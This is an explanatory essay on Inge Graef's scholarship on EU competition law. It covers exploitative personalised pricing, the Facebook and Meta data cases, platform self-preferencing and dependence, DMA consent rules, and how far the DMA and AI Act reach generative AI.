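As a remedy, the firm would have to stop using certain vulnerabilities to personalise its offers. The shopping platform could still advertise, but not use what it knows about users' exhaustion to time the advertisements. This is more practical than asking an authority to set millions of individual prices, but it may be easy to evade, because a firm barred from using one signal can often infer the same thing from another. An order would have to cover the inference as well as the data.

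Graef admits that the exact threshold for abuse "remains a key challenge". It is also hard to prove that people would have chosen differently without the targeted offer. An authority could compare users who saw the offer with similar users who did not, as large platforms routinely do in their own tests, but it would probably need the firm's records.

### Uber and the dying battery

Graef's best-known example is Uber, which, according to a 2016 radio report she cites, knows when a passenger's phone is about to run out of battery. It could use this to raise the fare when the passenger most needs a ride. Graef does not claim that anyone has proved Uber does this.

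One could argue that Uber is briefly dominant over that passenger. Competition authorities have sometimes defined markets very narrowly. For example, they define electricity markets by time because electricity is hard to store. In 2007, the UK's Competition Commission also found that even banks with less than 5% of the market had some market power because customers rarely switched. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would make each consumer a separate market.

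Graef argues that Uber would infringe Article 102 only if it were dominant in an overall market for taxi services or a similar market, which an authority would define in the ordinary way. If other taxi firms can serve the same passenger over time, a high fare on one evening is not a competition problem, though data protection or consumer law may still apply.

Requiring dominance keeps competition law from covering every shop that personalises an offer, but it also means that a passenger's loss alone does not establish an abuse. If two passengers paid the same inflated fare for the same reason, only the one who used a dominant company would have suffered an abuse. Graef accepts this because she wants Article 102 to deal with lasting market power.

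### Whose welfare should count?

The main alternative to her standard comes from Townley, Morrison and Yeung (2017), in *Big Data and Personalised Price Discrimination in EU Competition Law*. They find that consumers as a group are often better off when sellers can personalise prices. They would allow a practice that increases both consumer surplus and fairness, and prohibit one that reduces both. Where the two conflict, they prioritise consumer surplus, but a firm whose pricing reduces that surplus could still defend it as fair, for example because it removes a price difference between men and women.

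The two approaches can lead to different results in the three-buyer example. Suppose the seller charges 10, 6 and 3, because it needs discounts to attract the second and third buyers. Its profit is 13, up from 12 at the single price, and consumer surplus rises from 2 to 3, but the first buyer loses the whole surplus of 2. Townley and colleagues would see no abuse, since consumers gain overall. For Graef, if the seller charged the first buyer 10 by exploiting a vulnerability, and the loss was substantial, the other two buyers' gains would not prevent a finding of abuse.

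Townley and colleagues argue that a test based on overall surplus is more predictable and cheaper to enforce. They worry that competition law would become "unwieldy" if it also had to redistribute money between consumers, which tax and consumer law may do better.

Graef replies that overall surplus is not a stable measure either, because it changes whenever prices do. She also points out that personalised pricing removes a protection for vulnerable customers. When everyone pays the same price, people who compare offers keep it down for those who do not, but a firm that personalises prices can give the careful shoppers a discount and charge the others more. The second reply is stronger because it explains why an average can conceal the harm.

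Graef's own proposal still takes overall welfare into account. Even after a finding of abuse, the firm may offer an objective justification by showing that consumers as a whole clearly benefit, so a court could allow the prices of 10, 6 and 3. This part of her test resembles the one that Townley and colleagues prefer, except that they would require the authority to show that consumers lose overall.

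Reversing the burden of proof could decide many cases. Graef argues that both firms and authorities struggle to calculate how much surplus a firm has taken. If so, whoever has to prove the overall effect will often lose. Placing the burden on the firm is reasonable to the extent that it holds the data and designed the prices, but a firm whose pricing is harmless could also fail to prove it.

The defence Graef would allow is also narrower than a simple count of gains and losses, because the court would consider the kind of harm as well as its size. She warns against accepting "mere" monetary benefits to others as compensation for serious interference with people's choices. In pricing cases, her position is therefore fairly close to that of Townley and colleagues. They differ more on manipulation, because under her approach a firm could show that most customers saved money and still lose the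 case.

### What the German Facebook case settled

Graef's proposal borrows from data protection and consumer law, and she had already argued for bringing these fields and competition law closer together. Graef, Clifford and Valcke (2018), in *Fairness and enforcement*, observed that all three rest on a notion of fairness, which could help align their protections and enforcement. Graef and van Berlo (2020) added that each field should take account of how much market power a firm has.

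Yakovleva, Geursen and Arnbak (2020) warned in *Kaleidoscopic Data-Related Enforcement in the Digital Age* that several authorities might pursue the same practice independently, or borrow each other's concepts, and so enforce EU rules inconsistently.

In its 2019 decision against Facebook, which the Digital Clearinghouse had discussed, the Bundeskartellamt tested the limits of a competition authority's powers. People could use the network only if they let Facebook merge their data from other services and websites. The authority found that these terms conflicted with the GDPR and abused Facebook's dominance. Facebook argued that it needed extensive data to personalise users' experience, but the authority answered that this reasoning would allow the company to collect any data it liked.

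In August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision. It saw no evidence that Facebook had obtained users' agreement through coercion or exploitation, and thought the authority was discussing a data protection problem, not a competition one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed in June 2020, still in interim proceedings. It treated users' lack of choice, rather than the breach of the GDPR, as decisive. Users could not choose a less personalised service based only on what they did on Facebook itself. Graef welcomed the ruling because it linked competition law to consumer sovereignty.

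The Düsseldorf court then referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR where it needs to do so to establish an abuse. Compliance with the GDPR can be a "vital clue" to whether a dominant firm is competing by normal means. But the authority must consult the data protection authorities and cannot depart from their decisions on the same or similar conduct. In a case note quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw in *Competition* (2023), Graef called the power to find GDPR breaches the judgment's main outcome.

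The Court of Justice also ruled that users can validly consent to a dominant firm's use of their data, but that the firm's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary data processing without giving up the service. If necessary, the firm may charge an "appropriate fee" for an equivalent version without that processing.

Critics object that this makes privacy something people have to buy. Kuenzler defends the ruling in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, arguing that intervention by authorities and switching by consumers work best together. Graef's 2021 article gives a reason for doubt, since she argued there that the burden of protecting users should shift partly to firms, and a choice between paying and consenting still leaves users to protect themselves.

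In October 2024 Meta withdrew its appeal and the 2019 decision became final, so the Düsseldorf court never ruled on the merits. The case supports Graef's view that competition authorities can consider data protection and users' freedom of choice when they examine a dominant firm's terms. It offers much less support for the rest of her proposal. The Bundeskartellamt had based its decision on German competition law, and the Court of Justice did not decide whether Meta had infringed Article 102. The dispute was also about how Facebook collected and combined data, not about charging some people more or targeting them when they were vulnerable. None of the courts had to decide whether harm to the targeted consumers is enough to establish an abuse when others benefit, or whether a dominant firm must stop exploiting a vulnerability even after the user has freely consented to the use of the data.

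## What limits does she want on large platforms, and what does that mean for AI?

Large platforms have power over businesses as well as consumers. Hotels, app developers and online sellers reach many of their customers through a few companies, which can charge them more, push them down a ranking or remove them. When competition authorities assess such treatment, Graef wants them to look beyond the markets where the platform already competes. She also wants stricter limits on combining personal data. She appears to have published nothing devoted to foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses, so applying her ideas to them requires inference.

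### Three kinds of unequal treatment

In *Differentiated treatment in platform-to-business relations* (2019), Graef sorted unequal treatment into three types, depending on whether it exploits businesses, shuts out competitors or does both. She developed the third type in *Hybrid Differentiation and Competition Beyond Markets* (2020).

| Type | What the platform does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure self-preferencing | Favours its own service over rival services | A search engine shows its own shopping comparison service more prominently than others |
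| Pure secondary line differentiation | Favours some outside businesses over others in a market where it does not compete | A booking site ranks hotels higher if they pay more commission |
| Hybrid differentiation | Favours some outside businesses over others to help its own business elsewhere | A marketplace ranks sellers higher if they also buy its delivery service |

Competition lawyers use "secondary line" to describe harm to competition among a firm's customers, such as the hotels on a booking site. None of the three types is automatically illegal. Graef uses them to identify the harm an authority should look for.

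Graef uses Amazon as her example of a marketplace with a delivery service. In 2019 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Amazon gave better visibility to merchants that used its logistics. The merchants were not competing with Amazon in logistics, so the practice would mainly harm other delivery companies.

The usual legal category for this is tying, where a firm makes customers who want one product take another as well. But tying requires some coercion, and merchants could still sell on Amazon without using its logistics, though less visibly. Graef therefore also considered treating the better ranking as a kind of bundle discount that gives merchants visibility instead of money. She found a partial precedent in *British Gypsum* (1993), where a dominant plasterboard maker gave priority deliveries of plaster to customers who did not import plasterboard from its rivals.

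In December 2021 the Italian authority found an abuse and fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion. Existing law could therefore deal with at least this form of hybrid differentiation.

### When a platform removes a business

Graef was more worried about platforms that block a business completely. Unlockd made an app that showed people advertisements when they unlocked their phones and gave them points in return. In 2018 Google said it would remove the app from its Play Store for breaking a rule against interfering with devices or other apps. Google had no competing app, but Unlockd threatened its advertising income. A UK judge temporarily stopped the removal, but Unlockd ran out of money for the case and withdrew its claim in 2019.

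A removal like this resembles a refusal to deal. In such cases, the courts had usually asked whether the dominant firm was reserving a neighbouring market for itself. In *Tiercé Ladbroke* (1997), the organisers of French horse races refused to license sound and pictures to Ladbroke, which took bets in Belgium. The General Court found no abuse, partly because the organisers did not compete in Belgian betting. On that reasoning, Google's lack of a competing app would count in its favour. Graef called unjustified blocking the main situation in which EU competition law did not protect businesses effectively.

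The *Android Auto* judgment of 2025 has probably closed part of this gap. Google built the Play Store for outside developers, so a developer whose app is blocked should no longer have to prove that access is indispensable. The developer would still have to show harm to competition, which is harder when the platform is not active in the app's market.

Graef proposed giving more weight to economic dependence. Lexxion's *Re-imagining the Abuse of Economic Dependence in a Digital World* explains that some national laws, including those of Germany and Italy, protect firms that have no sufficient and reasonable way to switch to another trading partner. A toymaker that earns most of its income through one marketplace might qualify even if that marketplace is not dominant, because dependence concerns the marketplace's relationship with the toymaker rather than its position in the market.

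Graef explored using the concept of dependence inside and outside competition law. One starting point was the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which makes platforms give reasons for suspending a business and disclose the main factors behind their rankings. A platform can comply with these duties and still remove the business, so a rule on dependence would add protection. But it could also reward businesses that never tried to find other customers, so an authority would have to check whether realistic alternatives existed.

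### What the *Google Shopping* judgment settled

*Google Shopping* was a case of pure self-preferencing. Google showed its own comparison-shopping service in prominent boxes with pictures, while rival services appeared as plain links that Google's algorithms tended to push down the page. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024.

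The Court did not make self-preferencing unlawful in general. It relied on the facts that users concentrate on the first few results and that the rival services received much of their traffic from Google and could not effectively replace it. It also held that the *Bronner* test did not apply, because the rivals already had access to Google's results pages and the dispute was about unequal treatment on those pages.

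This is consistent with Graef's view that the category a case falls into does not determine its outcome. The Court also considered traffic that rivals could not replace, which resembles her concern with dependence. However, it was judging a dominant firm and created no separate protection for dependent businesses.

In 2020, before the appeals ended, Graef predicted that difficulties would remain whatever the courts decided, because the Commission had looked only at existing markets. She was right. Google competed with the comparison services it demoted, so the judgment offers little help to a business like Unlockd.

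### Can users' consent keep markets open?

The DMA avoids some of these problems because it requires no finding of abuse. Gatekeepers may not favour their own services in rankings, and they must offer businesses fair conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. But the rules cover only the services the Commission has designated. At the end of 2025 there were 23, belonging to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

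The draft DMA barred gatekeepers from combining personal data across services unless the user agreed, a rule based on the German Facebook decision. In *Why End-User Consent Cannot Keep Markets Contestable* (2021), Graef welcomed the restriction but objected to the exception for consent, her main criticism of the draft.

Her argument depends on what economists call data externalities. If Anna lets a company combine her email, search and location data, the company learns about her and about people with similar habits. Even if Ben, who is one of those people, refuses the same request, the company can use Anna's data to make better guesses about him. Rivals without such data fall further behind. Anna has no reason to think about Ben or the rivals when she clicks "accept", and Graef does not think she should have to.

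Graef proposed letting a gatekeeper combine a user's data from different services only when it needs to do so to perform a contract with that user. This would allow a travel planner that someone has asked to use their emails and maps, but not more personalised advertising. She accepted that services might become less personalised at first, but expected the limit to make it easier for rivals to attract customers.

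The final DMA still lets platforms combine users' personal data with their consent, but users who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent service. Meta instead asked Facebook and Instagram users to either let it combine their data for advertising or pay for a subscription. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million. Meta later promised to offer a version with less personalised advertising from 2026.

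There is some evidence against Graef's fear that most people would agree. The Commission reports that a "significant percentage" of users refused when Microsoft and Alphabet showed them consent screens, though it gives no figure. Her argument about externalities remains sound, because people who agree still reveal information about those who refuse.

Other DMA duties make it easier to leave a gatekeeper or use its products with those of other companies. Alphabet now lets people schedule daily, weekly or monthly transfers of their data with a single request, which is closer to the continuous transfers Graef wanted from powerful firms in 2020. In 2025 the Commission specified how Apple must make iPhones work with other companies' devices, such as smartwatches.

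Digital Markets Act (DMA) investigations take about twice the 12-month target, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*. The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for preventing developers from directing users to cheaper offers. Apple appealed, as did Meta. In its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, the Commission concluded that it was too early to amend the law.

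### New powers or fewer regulators?

Graef anticipated the problem of enforcement in a 2020 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, where she argued that enforcing platform rules effectively was more important than adding new ones. She has still supported one new power, with reservations.

In a 2024 report on Europe's economy, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi proposed a New Competition Tool. The Commission could use it to investigate a market that works badly and impose remedies without proving that anyone broke the law. For example, if customers rarely switch supplier, every firm in the market might have to make switching easier. Draghi would limit the tool to four areas:

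- tacit collusion, where firms avoid competing without an explicit agreement;
- markets where consumers particularly need protection;
- markets with weak economic resilience;
- markets where earlier remedies failed.

In *Draghi's new competition tool promises to revamp competition, but comes with challenges*, D'Amico and Graef (2024) called the tool a welcome addition. Investigators could spend their time finding the problem and a solution instead of proving an infringement. But competition authorities already struggle to design effective remedies, and the tool would need staff and expertise that the Commission lacks.

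D'Amico and Graef were also concerned about legitimacy, because a Commission that could impose rules on every present and future firm in a market would be acting partly as a legislator. The UK allows such market-wide remedies, while Germany allows them only against firms that contribute significantly to the problem. They suggested that the EU choose something in between, but did not say exactly what. Crofts and Hirst (2024) reported in *New competition chief Ribera sets high bar for any new EU powers* that the proposal already looked unlikely to succeed in October 2024.

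In later work with Bostoen, she considers a different reform, bringing existing rules together. *A typology of platform power and its regulation* defines power over markets as a platform's effect on competition and innovation. Power over individuals covers its effects on workers and business users as well as consumers. Power over society includes its influence on politics and public opinion, and its growing role in fields such as health and education that public bodies used to run.

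A platform that supplies schools with software may shut out competing suppliers, collect pupils' data and influence how teachers teach. Competition law deals mainly with the exclusion of competitors, and data protection law with the collection of data. Neither is designed to deal with influence over teaching.

Graef and Bostoen raise the option of a single regulator, which could avoid some duplicated investigations and would share information more easily. It would still face conflicts between aims, for instance when a rival needs data that users want to keep private. Giving the Commission the whole job would also face a legal obstacle, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection.

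### How regulators could use AI themselves

Better tools may help regulators even if the laws don't change. In *Charting a way forward for the use of data science* (2024), Graef, Laitenberger and Prüfer examine how competition authorities and other regulators could use machine learning and automated data collection.

An authority that suspects a marketplace of favouring its own products could use software to collect prices, ratings and rankings from the site, then train a model to estimate how much price and ratings affect a product's rank. If the marketplace's own products rank higher than similar products with similar prices and ratings, the authority has a reason to investigate.

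That result would not prove self-preferencing. The platform may rank products partly on information that outsiders cannot see, such as delivery failures or returns. The authority's test searches may also differ from those of real customers. Graef and her co-authors therefore want these methods to support human investigators, who can demand internal data and whose decisions must satisfy a court.

They hope that cheap, widely available methods will let small authorities, researchers and campaign groups check large companies. But the GDPR still applies to an authority that collects personal data, and some machine-learning results are hard to reproduce or explain to a judge.

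Graef leads the legal part of AI4POL, an EU-funded project that continues this work from 2025 to 2027. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, the project will explore tools for enforcing the DMA, the Data Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with a focus on financial services. The plans include a language model that translates legal jargon and a browser plug-in for people to report whether they understand laws. The project also studies how to regulate AI in areas such as credit scoring.

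### How far does the DMA reach AI?

Graef comes closest to discussing concentration in AI in the data science paper. She and her colleagues note that Alphabet and Meta adopted AI early, and that their success shows how data-driven markets favour early leaders and tend to tip towards one firm. They are discussing established businesses, such as online maps, and do not assess competition between foundation models. In 2025 Graef also contributed a chapter to a Dutch economics collection whose title is a question about how the Netherlands can become less dependent on big tech, a broader subject. Neither work establishes whether she thinks AI developers need special competition rules.

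The DMA lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Generative AI is not on the list, but *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes two ways it can still come under the law. A gatekeeper may build AI into a service the Commission has already designated, as Google does with AI summaries in its search engine. A separate AI product may also fit an existing category, such as virtual assistants.

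In the second case, the Commission would first have to designate the product. It normally presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and belongs to a large enough company. It can also designate a service below those thresholds after an investigation. In November 2025 it opened two such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which many AI developers rely on.

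The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* describes the competition problems European regulators see in AI. The group brings together competition, data protection, consumer, telecoms and media authorities. It endorsed the paper on 12 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025).

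The regulators' first concern is infrastructure and distribution, because a few companies control most cloud computing and gatekeepers can build their own assistants into products people already use. The regulators' second concern is data, especially records of how people interact with AI systems, which can give a leading firm the same self-reinforcing advantage as search data. The High-Level Group also says the EU still needs to clarify how far the DMA covers AI services.

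Graef's categories fit some of these situations, although these applications are inferences, not hers. A phone company that reserves certain functions for its own assistant would be self-preferencing. An assistant that recommends whichever restaurant pays the most commission would be treating outside businesses differently without competing with them. If the assistant's owner blocked an app because it threatened the owner's advertising income, that would be hybrid differentiation, as with Unlockd. Her objection to consent could also apply when a gatekeeper combines a person's chatbot conversations with their searches and emails.

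Economic dependence may be relevant to news publishers. PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers AI advantages in data and infrastructure access* reported that the Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI. A publisher that gets most of its readers through Google's search engine may find it hard to refuse terms it dislikes.

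### Why "systemic risk" is a different question

The AI Act classifies some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", based mainly on what a model can do and how much harm it might cause rather than on how powerful its developer is. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

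When judging a model's possible impact, the Commission may consider how many people and businesses use it, but it does not have to define a market or ask whether customers could switch. A new company could train a model above the threshold and have almost no customers, while a dominant phone maker could shut out competing assistants by putting a much smaller model on every device it sells.

### Should generative AI become a core platform service?

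The case for adding generative AI to the DMA's list, according to *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), is that the leading companies' advantages will probably become entrenched without regulation. The paper argues that building the most advanced models is too expensive for smaller companies, universities and public institutions. Listing generative AI would let the Commission impose duties on the largest providers without first proving an abuse.

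The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, argues the opposite in a white paper. It warns that early rules could discourage innovation before the structure of AI markets has settled. Rules written for current chatbots might also be poorly suited to later products.

The better choice depends partly on where competition is most likely to fail. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) finds that tipping and lock-in are most likely in products built on foundation models, particularly where phone makers combine them with operating systems. The DMA already covers the main mobile operating systems, so the Commission can address much of this without a new category. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many of those the Commission consulted wanted the law to cover more of AI and cloud computing,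 but the Commission chose to concentrate on enforcing the existing rules.

That is reasonable as long as gatekeepers' own products remain the main way people use AI. It would work less well if people chose hotels, shops and news through an independent chatbot that the Commission could not fit into any category on the list. Businesses could then depend on that chatbot as heavily as they now depend on a search engine, without the DMA's protection.
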